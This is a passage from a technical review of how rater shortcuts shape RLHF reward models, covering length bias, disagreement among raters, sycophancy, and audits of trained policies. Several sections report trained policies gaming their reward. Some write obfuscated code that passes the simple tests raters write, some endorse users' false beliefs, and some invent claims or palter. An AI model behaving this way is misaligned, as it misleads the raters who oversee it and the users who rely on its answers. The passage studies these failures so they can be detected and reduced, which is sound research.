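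Win rates also don't measure how much a choice matters. In the paper's example, a chatbot helps high school students with college applications, and most of the customers who give feedback come from high-income families. They would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid program for low-income students, so the reward model learns to score that information lower. Low-income students lose information they badly need for the sake of a small convenience to the majority. Likewise, a checker who knows that an answer is dangerous gets one vote, the same as a rater who finds the other answer slightly too short.

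Shirali and colleagues argue that a single model for everyone should learn the average of the groups' rewards instead of the Borda count. That is reasonable when groups want different things, but it wouldn't help much when some of them judge badly. Averaging the three invented groups' log odds gives a weight of 1.13 on correctness and 0.66 on length, so a wrong answer two units longer would still beat a correct one by 0.19.

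### Quality gaps that raters don't notice

So far, each group has had a fixed success rate. In practice, the same rater may easily spot the better response in one pair and miss it in the next. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, builds a theory around this. It starts from rational inattention, an idea from economics in which people weigh the benefit of better information against the effort of getting it. For a given pair, the log odds of choosing A over B are:

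$$\text{log odds} = \text{default} + \text{attention multiplier} \times \text{quality gap}$$

The quality gap is the difference a rater would see after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier determines how strongly that difference affects the label. The default covers everything that influences the choice regardless of quality, such as position, format or length. Xing presents the formula as a simplification that rational inattention motivates but doesn't strictly imply.

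All the invented raters fit this formula. If the gap between a right and a wrong answer is 1, the multiplier is 2.94 for checkers and 0.62 for recall raters. Length raters have a multiplier of zero and a default of 2.2 towards the longer answer. Coin tossers have zero for both.

The formula separates two reasons for an even split. The responses may be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way that few raters notice. A standard reward model fits a score gap near zero in both cases. The wrong boiling point in the pasta example is an instance of the second case. Xing argues that many of the mistakes that matter most for safety are too, such as a plan that looks helpful but creates risks later.

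Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most raters are right about every pair. In Xing's example, responses A, B and C have true qualities of 2, 1 and 0. The table uses Xing's setup with its scale factor set to 0.2.

| Pair | Quality gap | Attention multiplier | Log odds | Votes for the better response | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 55% | 47% |
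| A and C | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 55% | 63% |
| B and C | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 73% | 65% |

This could happen if B and C take the same approach, so C's mistake stands out next to B, while A takes a different approach that is harder to compare with either. If each pair is equally common, the fitted scores are about 0.52 for A, 0.63 for B and 0 for C. The reward model ranks B first, although A is the best response and wins both its comparisons.

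The reversal happens because training adjusts the scores until each response's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. With 100 votes on each pair, A wins 110 votes, B wins 118 and C wins 72. The reward model therefore ranks the responses by total wins, as the Borda count does, and B comes first because raters could easily see that it was better than C.

Xing also gives an exact test for whether any set of scores can fit the log odds. The log odds must add up to zero around every loop of responses. Here, they are 0.2 for A over B, 1.0 for B over C and −0.2 for C over A, which add up to 1.0, so no scores can fit. When attention is equal on every pair, the log odds pass the test because all the gaps are multiplied by the same number.

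Some biases also leave the loops consistent. If raters give the same bonus per unit of length in every comparison, the bonus acts as part of each response's score, and the loops still add up to zero. So a developer who finds no inconsistent loops can't conclude that the reward is free of length bias.

### Why the labels can't settle it

Each pair provides one number, its log odds, but the formula has three unknowns. Log odds of 0.2 could come from a quality gap of 0.2 and a multiplier of 1, from a gap of 2 and a multiplier of 0.1, or from two equally good responses and a default of 0.2. Xing proves that this ambiguity holds for whole datasets. Any set of quality scores can fit the choice probabilities perfectly, given suitable defaults. Training a larger reward model on the same labels would not resolve the ambiguity.

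Recording who gave each label only partly helps. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) model each rater as having a separate bias towards a visible feature of the response, such as length. They prove that if the raters' assignments overlap enough, the labels determine how much more biased one rater is than another, but not how biased the raters are on average. The average is undetermined because adding 0.5 to every rater's bias towards length and subtracting 0.5 from the reward for length leaves every predicted choice the same.

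In the invented pool, the labels could show that the length raters favor long answers far more than the checkers do, but not whether the checkers are neutral and the length raters biased, or whether length makes answers better and the checkers undervalue it. Control pairs can distinguish these two cases, because the better answer in each pair is determined independently of the raters' votes.

Finding hidden groups is even harder when the labels are anonymous. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone can't identify hidden types of rater, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses. The latent-class model for sorting raters avoids this problem because it uses many answers from each rater on pairs with a known right answer.

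### Inconsistent loops in Chatbot Arena

Xing looked for inconsistent loops in 57,477 votes on 64 language models from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31% of the votes, then kept only pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes, and only the largest group of models connected by those pairs. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models.

Xing then found the scores that best fitted these votes, one per model, and measured how much of the variation in the log odds these scores couldn't reproduce. This cyclic share was 4.2%. Chance alone makes some loops inconsistent, so Xing also simulated 2,000 sets of votes in which the Bradley–Terry model was exactly true. Their cyclic share averaged 2.5%, and very few reached 4.2% (p = 0.008). Sampling noise is therefore unlikely to explain all of the inconsistency.

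The result depends somewhat on how Xing treated the votes. It held with a minimum of 50 or 200 votes per pair (p = 0.046 and 0.008). But counting each tie as half a win for each model weakened it to p = 0.06, and it disappeared when Xing also included pairs with fewer votes. No single loop of three models stood out, so the evidence comes from all the loops together.

Limited attention could explain the inconsistent loops, but so could pooling votes from many visitors and prompts. For example, if one model is better at coding and another at poetry, combining topics can create loops even if every visitor judges perfectly. Xing says the result is consistent with the attention theory but doesn't rule out other explanations. The analysis also covers only the pairs of models the website showed.

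The inconsistency is small. Using one score per model loses about 0.0034 bits of information per vote, or about 0.0013 after a rough correction for noise, compared with 1 bit in a fair coin toss. This is mildly reassuring for a developer who uses a single score, but it is little evidence that the score rewards the right things, because every loop could be consistent even if most visitors shared a preference for length.

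### One rater for short texts and one for long

Length raters push the reward in one direction only if they agree on whether longer or shorter is better. If half of the length raters in the invented pool chose the shorter answer instead, they would have the same effect on the training pairs as coin tossers, and the weight on length would be zero. But when opposite preferences cancel out in the reward, the trained model may still please neither side.

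*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the effect of mixed labels with coffee. One person likes it iced and the other likes it hot. A model that learns from their pooled choices, without knowing who made which choice, learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither of them prefers.

The researchers then tried the same thing with text. They trained one small language model on sentences of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and another on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens, and used the two as artificial raters. Each rater tended to choose the text to which it gave the higher average probability per token, so one favored short texts and the other long ones. For each of 32,768 pairs of texts, a randomly chosen rater supplied the label. The researchers used the pooled labels to train a third language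 model, which initially wrote sentences of all lengths up to 50 tokens. After training, it wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either rater did.

In a comparison run, a single artificial rater liked both short and long sentences but not medium ones. The model trained on that rater's labels learned to write both short and long ones. A model can therefore learn two preferences if one rater holds both, so the failure came from treating two raters as one.

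The raters' combined choices didn't favor medium-length sentences, either. Averaging the two raters' choices, which the paper reports for each combination of lengths, shows that short sentences beat medium ones about 60% of the time and medium ones beat long ones about 57% of the time. These raters were also programs with extreme and opposite preferences, and the researchers trained the language model directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. The simulation shows that this failure can occur, but it doesn't measure how often it does.

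Shirali and colleagues reach a similar result in theory, using an example where a tiny majority made up of mild preferences outweighs strong preferences on both sides. A third of raters strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but come first in the Borda count because they beat each alternative about 50.3% of the time.

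### Contested pairs that score like agreed ones

If raters split evenly between two responses, a reward model that reflected their judgments accurately would at least give the two nearly equal scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Diverging Preferences*, using two datasets with several raters per pair of responses. They counted a pair as contested if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs, and 39% were contested. In HelpSteer2, three to five people judged each of about 12,000 pairs, and 24% were contested.

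The researchers trained reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 unseen pairs. They used AUROC to measure whether contested pairs had smaller score gaps than pairs on which raters agreed. Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Two large public reward models, Skywork's and NVIDIA's, scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref. If anything, contested pairs had slightly larger score gaps than agreed ones.

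Developers often reduce several raters' labels to a majority vote before training, which would hide the disagreement. On MultiPref, training on every individual label instead didn't make the reward model better at identifying the pairs that divide raters (AUROC fell from 0.46 to 0.44). It made the model less confident in general, lowering the average predicted probability for the higher-scoring response from 79% to 67% even on pairs where raters agreed.

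The mixture formula alone doesn't explain this. Under the formula, an evenly split vote should produce a score gap of zero on the pair that raters voted on. For a new pair, the reward model has to estimate the gap from the text. If one response is much longer, and longer responses usually win in the training data, the model may score it much higher even though raters would split over this particular difference in length. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but it fits the researchers' analysis of why raters disagreed. Differences in verbosity played a part in 38% of the contested MultiPref pairs they examined and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones, while errors in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24%.

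Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from personal taste rather than rater mistakes. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about scores, because they assigned the causes by reading the prompts and responses. They could see that two responses differed in length, but not whether raters had treated length as a matter of taste or as a shortcut.

### How much length ends up in real reward models

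In public preference data, chosen responses tend to be longer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier findings that reward models can learn from this to treat length as a stand-in for quality. It also notes that removing the link between length and reward can lower a reward model's accuracy, particularly on prompts where raters want a longer answer. Part of the weight on length may therefore reflect something raters value.

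Artificial biases avoid this ambiguity because the researchers know the feature is unrelated to quality. Ferrara and colleagues added signatures with different first names to the responses in a public dataset, then simulated 60 raters who favored some kinds of name over others. A rater with the average bias, about 1.0 in log odds, would choose the response with the favored name 73% of the time if both responses were equally good. After direct preference optimization on these labels, the model gave the favored kind of signature a probability of 0.96, up from about one half. With real raters' labels from MultiPref, direct preference optimization made responses longer.

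*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated several surface features and compared how human raters and preference models (models that predict which response people will choose) judged them. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. The paper traces these biases to features that differ between the chosen and rejected responses in the training data. If so, reward models can exaggerate their raters' habits or apply them where the raters wouldn't. The longer wrong answer in the invented example is one such case, since most raters would have rejected it.

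*PIKA* (2025), which presents a set of AI-written training data, found a weaker effect. A reward model scored five responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The highest-scoring response was also the longest for 30.8% of the prompts, compared with about 20% expected if length had no bearing on the score. The correlation between length and score was 0.31, and *PIKA* concludes that length wasn't the main factor. That seems fair, but the responses were all quite long, at roughly 1,300 tokens, and the analysis doesn't separate length from quality.

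Math problems allow a cleaner test because an answer can be made shorter or longer without changing whether it is correct. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses grade-school problems, with correct answers expanded to an average of 477 words. By its standard, a reward model may favor detail, but it fails if extra words make it score a wrong answer above a right one. The 0.29 in the worked example is the same failure.

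### Training on one strategy at a time

Researchers could sort raters by how they judge and train a separate reward model on each group's labels, which would show directly what each strategy contributes. No published study appears to have done this. In the invented pool, the checkers' labels alone would give weights of 2.94 on correctness and 0 on length, while the length raters' labels would give 0 on correctness and 2.20 on length. Real groups would overlap much more, but an experiment could check whether their weights differ in the same direction.

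Some studies come close. Malaviya and colleagues trained models on questions written by low-effort crowdworkers, not on comparisons of responses. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) clusters raters by preference and trains one reward model per cluster, but such clusters could mix taste with strategy.

Raters followed different instructions for two parts of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, so some comparisons record which response was more helpful and honest, and others record which was more harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each part and one on both. They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, each paired with a safe response and a harmful one.

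| Training labels | Scored the harmful response higher | Matched raters' choices on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but scored the harmful response higher about seven times as often as the harmlessness model did. Separating labels by how raters judged can therefore reveal a conflict that the pooled score hides. But these raters judged differently because of their instructions, which the developer knew. When raters differ in their judgment strategies instead, the developer has to infer the groups, and sorting mistakes would make the separate reward models look more alike than they should.

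### Would enough labels solve the problem?

More labels average out random noise but leave structured noise in place. In the worked example, with 1,000 labels for each of the two kinds of pair, the estimated weight on length would be 0.59, give or take about 0.10. With 100,000 of each, the estimate would still be 0.59, but the margin would shrink to 0.01.

*AnyRank* (2026) describes the same effect in a ranking of robot controllers. One controller always scores 0.85 points. Another scores 1 point 70% of the time and 0 otherwise, so it has a lower average but wins 70% of direct comparisons. As the data grows, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the second controller higher with increasing statistical confidence.

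Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that for any method that learns only from such comparisons, there is some mixture of hidden contexts for which its ranking differs from the ranking by average value, even with unlimited labels. A dataset can still lead to the right ranking, but the number of labels alone can't guarantee it.

The choice of responses to compare also affects the result, however many labels there are. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups of raters and three responses. The first two responses are equally common in the data, and the second has the highest average reward. With the raters' preferences held fixed, the fitted model ranks the second response above the first when the third makes up 2% of the alternatives, but below it when the third makes up 4%.

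When low attention is the only problem affecting raters' judgments, collecting more labels can work but quickly becomes expensive. Xing calculates the minimum number needed to tell which of two responses is better. For a quality gap of 1 and an error rate of at most 5%, the minimum is 4 labels if the attention multiplier is 1, but 325 if it is 0.1. If the multiplier is zero, no number is enough. Helping raters notice the difference could therefore cost far less than collecting more labels from inattentive raters.

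In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) derive a limit on how far a reward model's error on its training labels can differ from its error across the population of users. The limit shrinks towards zero as more raters are added, but with a fixed set of raters it stays above zero however many labels each one provides, because those raters may not be typical.

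In apparent contrast, *PrefMoE* (2026) found that methods that learned a single reward performed worse as the pool grew from 10 to 100 raters, with the total number of labels held constant, on a set of simulated control tasks. The paper attributes this to the wider range of conflicting criteria. The two results are compatible because a larger pool gives a more accurate picture of the average rater, but a reward that fits the average rater may still be a poor guide to the task. If 30% of the rater population judges by length, recruiting more raters brings the estimate closer to 0.59, not to zero.

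For a fixed budget, the limit that Barreto and colleagues derive is lowest when every label comes from a different rater. But with only one label from each rater, a developer can't tell a rater who checks the answers from one who always picks the longer answer.

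## Checking whether training exploits the raters' shortcuts

A reward model's weight on length affects users only through the policy. Training can turn a small difference in score between two responses into a large difference in how often the policy writes them. An auditor has to check whether the responses that became more common are better or only look better to raters.

### How training enlarges a small advantage

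The penalty for drifting from the starting model is usually a coefficient, β, times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved. *Reward Bias Substitution* gives the formula for the policy with the highest average score after subtracting this penalty:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model writes response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r(x,y)$ is the response's score. For two responses to the same prompt, training therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by a factor that depends on their score gap:

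$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \; e^{\,(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

In the invented pool of raters, a wrong answer two units longer than the right one scored 0.288 points higher. Suppose the starting model writes the short right answer 80% of the time and the long wrong one 20% of the time. With β = 0.2, the odds of the long wrong answer rise by a factor of $e^{0.288/0.2}$, or about 4.2, and its share grows to 51%. With β = 0.1, its share grows to 82%.

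Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models can therefore rank all responses identically and still produce very different policies, and a test of ranking accuracy won't show the difference.

If most raters in the pool would still choose the short, correct answer, the policy is exploiting an error in the reward model, and new labels on the policy's responses would reveal it. The problem is harder to detect when the responses also mislead the raters.

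Accuracy can rise even as responses get longer. Suppose 79% of the starting model's responses are short and right, 20% are long and wrong, and 1% are long and right. A long right answer scores 1.18 points more than a short right one, so with β = 0.2, training multiplies the odds of the long one relative to the short one by more than 360. After training, 69% of responses are long and right, 16% are long and wrong, and 15% are short and right. The share of long responses has risen from 21% to 85%, and accuracy has risen from 80% to 84%.

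Real training only approaches the ideal that the formula describes. Training can reinforce only the responses that the policy produces. With eight attempts per prompt, a response with a probability of 1% appears for only about 8% of prompts, so the policy may learn to pad its wrong answers before it produces the long right ones.

### Agreement with the user

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that training makes a behavior more common if, among the starting model's responses, the behavior correlates positively with $e^{r/\beta}$, the factor in the formula. (The paper writes β for the inverse of the penalty coefficient, and uses "sycophancy" to mean endorsing a user's false belief.) Wrong answers meet this condition in the first example above but not in the second.

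When training pressure is weak, sycophancy increases whenever agreeing responses score higher on average than correcting ones. Under strong pressure, a few agreeing responses with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if correcting responses score higher on average. Training has little effect on sycophancy when the starting model almost always agrees or almost always corrects, because its responses vary too little.

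The paper traces the difference in average scores back to how raters choose between a response that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, agreeing responses score higher on average exactly when the log odds of choosing the agreeing response, averaged over all such pairs, are positive. This average can be negative even when raters usually favor agreement. For example, if they choose the agreeing response 60% of the time on nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time on the tenth, the average is −0.09.

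Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favor agreement because a supportive reply seems kinder or because the raters share the user's misconception. They conjecture that the second problem, a failure of recall, is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses. Nobody has tested this, but a developer who records who wrote each prompt could.

To see how common the problem is, the researchers took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had another model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As they drew more responses, the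 one they kept was sycophantic more often on the prompts where endorsing the error had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

This supports the step from reward to behavior, but the step from raters to reward is still theoretical because the experiment started with trained reward models and didn't examine the labels they were trained on.

### A reward built from raters' tests

The shortcuts so far have involved judging by impression, such as preferring responses that are longer or that agree with the rater. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied whether training can also exploit raters who check whether responses are correct. In one of their tasks, programming, each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all.

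In a pilot, people judging programs mostly wrote simple tests, about 2.4 per program, and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers based a reward on this habit. A program earned 1 point if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were those that the most programs from the starting model could pass.

The reward was good by the usual standard of agreement with raters. Its correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between one human's verdicts and another's (0.63). True correctness correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49.

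In the second task, reading comprehension, the policy had to choose between two answers to a question about a long text and argue for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one based on human judgments of such arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena.

In the main study, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Thirty-five freelancers recruited on Upwork had three minutes per reading question. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether a response came from before or after training. Approval rose in all three setups, but correctness barely changed.

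| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong responses approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |
| Reading, reward from judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |

False approvals rose by 18.3 points on programs and by up to 24.1 points on reading questions. These rates cover only questions that both the starting model and the trained policy got wrong, so the increase doesn't come from the trained policy attempting different questions.

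The programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs than on the starting model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, so they hadn't become careless. But the trained policy's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote, while the starting model's typically failed the first. On one problem, the starting model's program passed 58% of the full set of tests, and the rater found the missing case just by reading the code. The trained policy's program passed only 33%, but its control flow was so tangled that the rater fell back on writing three tests, all of which the program passed.

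Passing a simple test is a kind of cue, like length. It becomes weaker evidence of quality once training has rewarded it, because training favors any program that passes, whether or not the rest of the program works. The checkers in the invented pool were right 95% of the time, but accuracy measured on the starting model's responses may not hold after training.

In another run, the researchers rewarded only programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, and false approvals increased much less. This suggests that the narrow reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general. However, the evidence on programs comes from only ten raters, and the researchers wrote the reward by hand instead of learning it from labels.

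### The dispute over the reading task

The reading results have not held up well. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found that the study's code cut each text off after about 480 tokens, although the texts averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the shortened texts as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the text, so it could reward an argument for being plausible but couldn't tell whether it was true.

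Chandna and colleagues reran the setup based on Chatbot Arena votes, but gave both models the full text, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they cut the text again but kept the other changes, the policy did barely better than guessing, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, though the older model or the prompting may have contributed to the original pattern.

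Wen's team told the critics that limited information was part of the design, since real raters can't check long texts either. That is true of many rating jobs, but the paper never mentions the cuts, and a developer would normally give the policy the text it has to answer questions about. The 24.1 points are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. They may still indicate what happens when neither the policy nor the reward model has access to the facts and only a persuasive argument can earn reward. The critics didn't repeat the human part of the study, so nobody knows how raters would have judged the more accurate policy.

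The criticism affects the programming result less. The experiment's code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But correctness rose when the reward required passing every test, so the policy could have learned to write better programs. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this training.

They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in real products trained on user feedback. They question how often it happens with paid raters. Later experiments with more direct incentives do find misleading text. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a policy was rewarded only for changing a simulated listener's belief. After 100 training steps, it went from inventing about one claim per game to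 inventing more than six. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised both evaluators' satisfaction and the frequency of unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). Because the first study rewarded persuasion directly, it shows what a policy can learn when truth doesn't affect the reward, not what it would learn from typical preference labels.

### Why responses get longer

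Length is the easiest cue to track during training. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained two sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models, with a public reward model. The larger model's responses on the chat test Arena-Hard doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, and its win rate on AlpacaEval, a similar test that corrects for length, rose from 50.2% to 53.5%. The smaller model's Arena-Hard score rose from 66.6 to 85.8, but its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 40.1% to 33.9%.

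The researchers also tried scaling down the reward for longer responses. The smaller model then reached the same Arena-Hard score (85.9) with 1,377 tokens instead of 2,374, so most of the extra length wasn't necessary for that score. Both tests use AI judges, however, so they don't show whether human raters would have liked the longer responses.

Responses can also get longer during training without any human raters. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward came from a checklist, and responses grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer responses satisfied more of the items that require something to be present, but not more of those that require something to be absent. They also contained more claims, each of which could be wrong. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, responses to legal and financial questions grew from about 2,000 to 4,900 tokens with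 every AI verifier used for training. The paper notes that the added length could be useful elaboration, padding or exploitation of the reward.

The training algorithm can also make responses longer. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, cites a finding that GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, has a bias in its loss that lengthens responses, especially wrong ones. Training data affects length too. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), one model's responses grew longer when it trained on two datasets but collapsed in length when it trained on only one of them. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the median length fell during training with both clean and noisy rewards. Longer responses alone therefore don't show an auditor that raters' shortcuts are responsible. A second run with the same algorithm and prompts,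 but a reward for correctness alone, would show how much responses lengthen without those shortcuts.

### An audit of the trained policy

The reward curve is no help in detecting exploitation, since the score should rise either way. Wu trained reward models on partly corrupted labels and used them to pick the best of several responses. With half the labels corrupted, the picks were no better than random ones, but their scores still rose steadily as the number of responses to choose from increased. The auditor needs information from outside the reward model:

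1. Before training, draw several responses per prompt from the starting model and keep the one with the highest score. If the winners are longer or more agreeable than the average response but no more accurate, the reward model already has a problem.
2. During training, save copies of the policy and have each one answer the same set of prompts, which training must not use. Record length, formatting, expressed confidence, agreement with users' false beliefs, and accuracy on questions with known answers.
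3. After training, select prompts and collect one response to each from the starting model and one from the trained policy. Hide which is which from the raters, and don't show anyone the same prompt twice.
4. Have the usual raters judge the responses under their usual conditions. Have careful raters judge the same responses without a time limit, using sources and full sets of tests.
5. For each model, compare the two groups' verdicts and calculate how often the usual raters approve a wrong response.

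The first step takes little compute and can be revealing. In the example where 20% of responses are long and wrong and the rest are short and right, the highest-scoring response is wrong 59% of the time when chosen from four and 97% of the time when chosen from sixteen. Because this method uses only the ranking, it doesn't show how far training with a particular β would move the model.

The second step should cover several cues even if the developer is worried about only one. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, adding a length penalty to the reward shortened responses from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 56% to 41%. An auditor who tracked only length would have called the penalty a success. The paper also proves that tests on a fixed set of responses can't reliably show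 whether a correction has removed a bias or moved it to another cue, even if the tests include the true quality of every response, so the auditor has to examine what the trained policy writes.

Wen and colleagues' design is worth copying for the third step. They chose 100 questions that both models answered correctly, 100 that both answered incorrectly, and 50 that only one answered correctly. They weighted the results to reflect how common each case was. This gives enough wrong responses to compare without distorting the overall rates. With 100 wrong responses from each model and one verdict on each, a rise in false approvals from 30% to 48% would have a margin of error of about 13 points, and somewhat more if a few raters supplied most of the verdicts.

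### What would count against exploitation

The combination of results matters more than any single trend.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy rises, and both groups of raters prefer the new responses | Real improvement, even if the responses are longer |
| The usual raters approve more, but accuracy and careful raters' verdicts don't improve | The policy exploits the raters' shortcuts |
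| The score rises, but neither group of raters approves more | The policy exploits the reward model, and raters can still see the problem |
| Length grows just as much with a reward for correctness alone | The algorithm or the data |

The strongest evidence against exploitation would be that accuracy rises about as much as approval and the gap between the usual raters and the careful ones doesn't widen. In the corrected reading experiment, accuracy rose along with reward, which meets the first condition if the reward model's score is taken as the measure of approval. The runs without a length penalty in *Reward Bias Substitution* are also mildly reassuring, because confidence and factual accuracy didn't change during training. Neither experiment had human raters judge the responses.

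A rise in the false-approval rate doesn't by itself show that training exploited the raters' shortcuts. Suppose the starting model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and raters approve 12 of those answers, or 30%. The trained model gets 20 wrong, and raters approve 10 of them, or 50%. The rate rose because the trained model stopped making the obvious mistakes, but users receive fewer convincing wrong answers. Comparing only questions that both models got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did, avoids much of this problem.

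Careful raters can be misled too, and on questions of taste they may have different preferences from the usual raters. The auditor can test the careful raters' reliability by including in their sample some of the trained policy's responses that contain known errors, since training has made that policy's errors the hardest to spot.

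## Choosing instructions, time and tools for raters

A developer who finds that a policy exploits raters' shortcuts can collect the next labels differently. Each choice, from recruitment to pay, makes some judgment strategies easier and others harder. Few experiments have changed one of these choices and measured the effect on preference labels. Most of the evidence comes from fact-checking, reading comprehension and judging whether documents are relevant to a search, so it predicts the direction of an effect more reliably than its size.

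### Whom to recruit

Specialists can rely on memory more safely and know what to check, but they are expensive. For *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test of reward models that handle images, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) offered experts $250 an hour. On academic and math questions, the experts reviewed pairs in which only one response had the right final answer. The researchers removed 40% of these pairs because the experts found flawed reasoning behind the right answer, which a rater who checked only the final answer would have missed. No cheaper raters judged the same pairs, so nobody knows how many of the flaws they would have caught.

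Raters with a lower price can cost more once unusable work is discarded. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples and local students cost $68.75. But the researchers disregarded more than half of the crowdworkers, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. The students were right 80.8% of the time, so 100 correct labels from them cost about $85. The paper also reports a cost of $59.82 per 100 correct labels from crowdworkers, but that figure can't include the cost of discarding workers because it is below $93.33.

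The company that supplies the raters may also affect their judgments. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected comparisons from more than 6,400 people, requiring a relevant degree for science questions and software engineering experience for code. One vendor's raters mostly called a response "better", while another's, who judged the non-English pairs, more often chose "slightly better". The researchers suggest that the first vendor may have trained its raters to give stronger verdicts, or that the second vendor's prompts were easier. Developers who record the vendor with each label can at least check for such differences.

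### What to tell them

The instructions depend on whose judgment the labels are meant to represent. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' judgment from raters who supply their own evidence. InstructGPT's designers took the first approach. They wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", answered raters' questions about edge cases, and selected raters partly by agreement with the designers' rankings. If the developer wants raters' own tastes, correcting those tastes removes the information the developer wants, but telling raters to check facts still makes sense.

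Training can change how people turn what they value into a choice. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people a game in which a vehicle crosses a grid, losing a point per move and gaining points for coins and for reaching a goal. They trained one group to prefer short stretches of play that earned more points, and another to prefer stretches whose decisions came closer to the best possible play. With ten people per group, both trained groups followed their assigned rule significantly more closely than an untrained group when comparing stretches.

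This didn't always produce a better reward. Labels from people trained to judge decisions led to good play more often than untrained people's labels, but labels from people trained to count points did so less often. When the researchers trained people on one game and tested them on another, only the simpler rule carried over, which they attribute to fatigue. Rewording the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people's choices towards counting points, while asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect.

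These two rules usually make no difference when raters judge a single response from a language model. But the training method could use worked examples, practice pairs and feedback to teach raters a checking procedure. The failed transfer is a reason to practice on the same kind of task and keep the procedure short.

Asking raters for a reason can also encourage care. *The many benefits of annotator rationales for relevance judgments* analyzed over 10,000 judgments of web pages and found that requiring a specific type of rationale made them more reliable, while experienced crowdworkers took no longer. However, the choice-blindness experiment showed that people can explain choices they never made. A link to a source or the output of a test is harder to invent than a sentence about why a response seemed better.

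### One procedure for everyone
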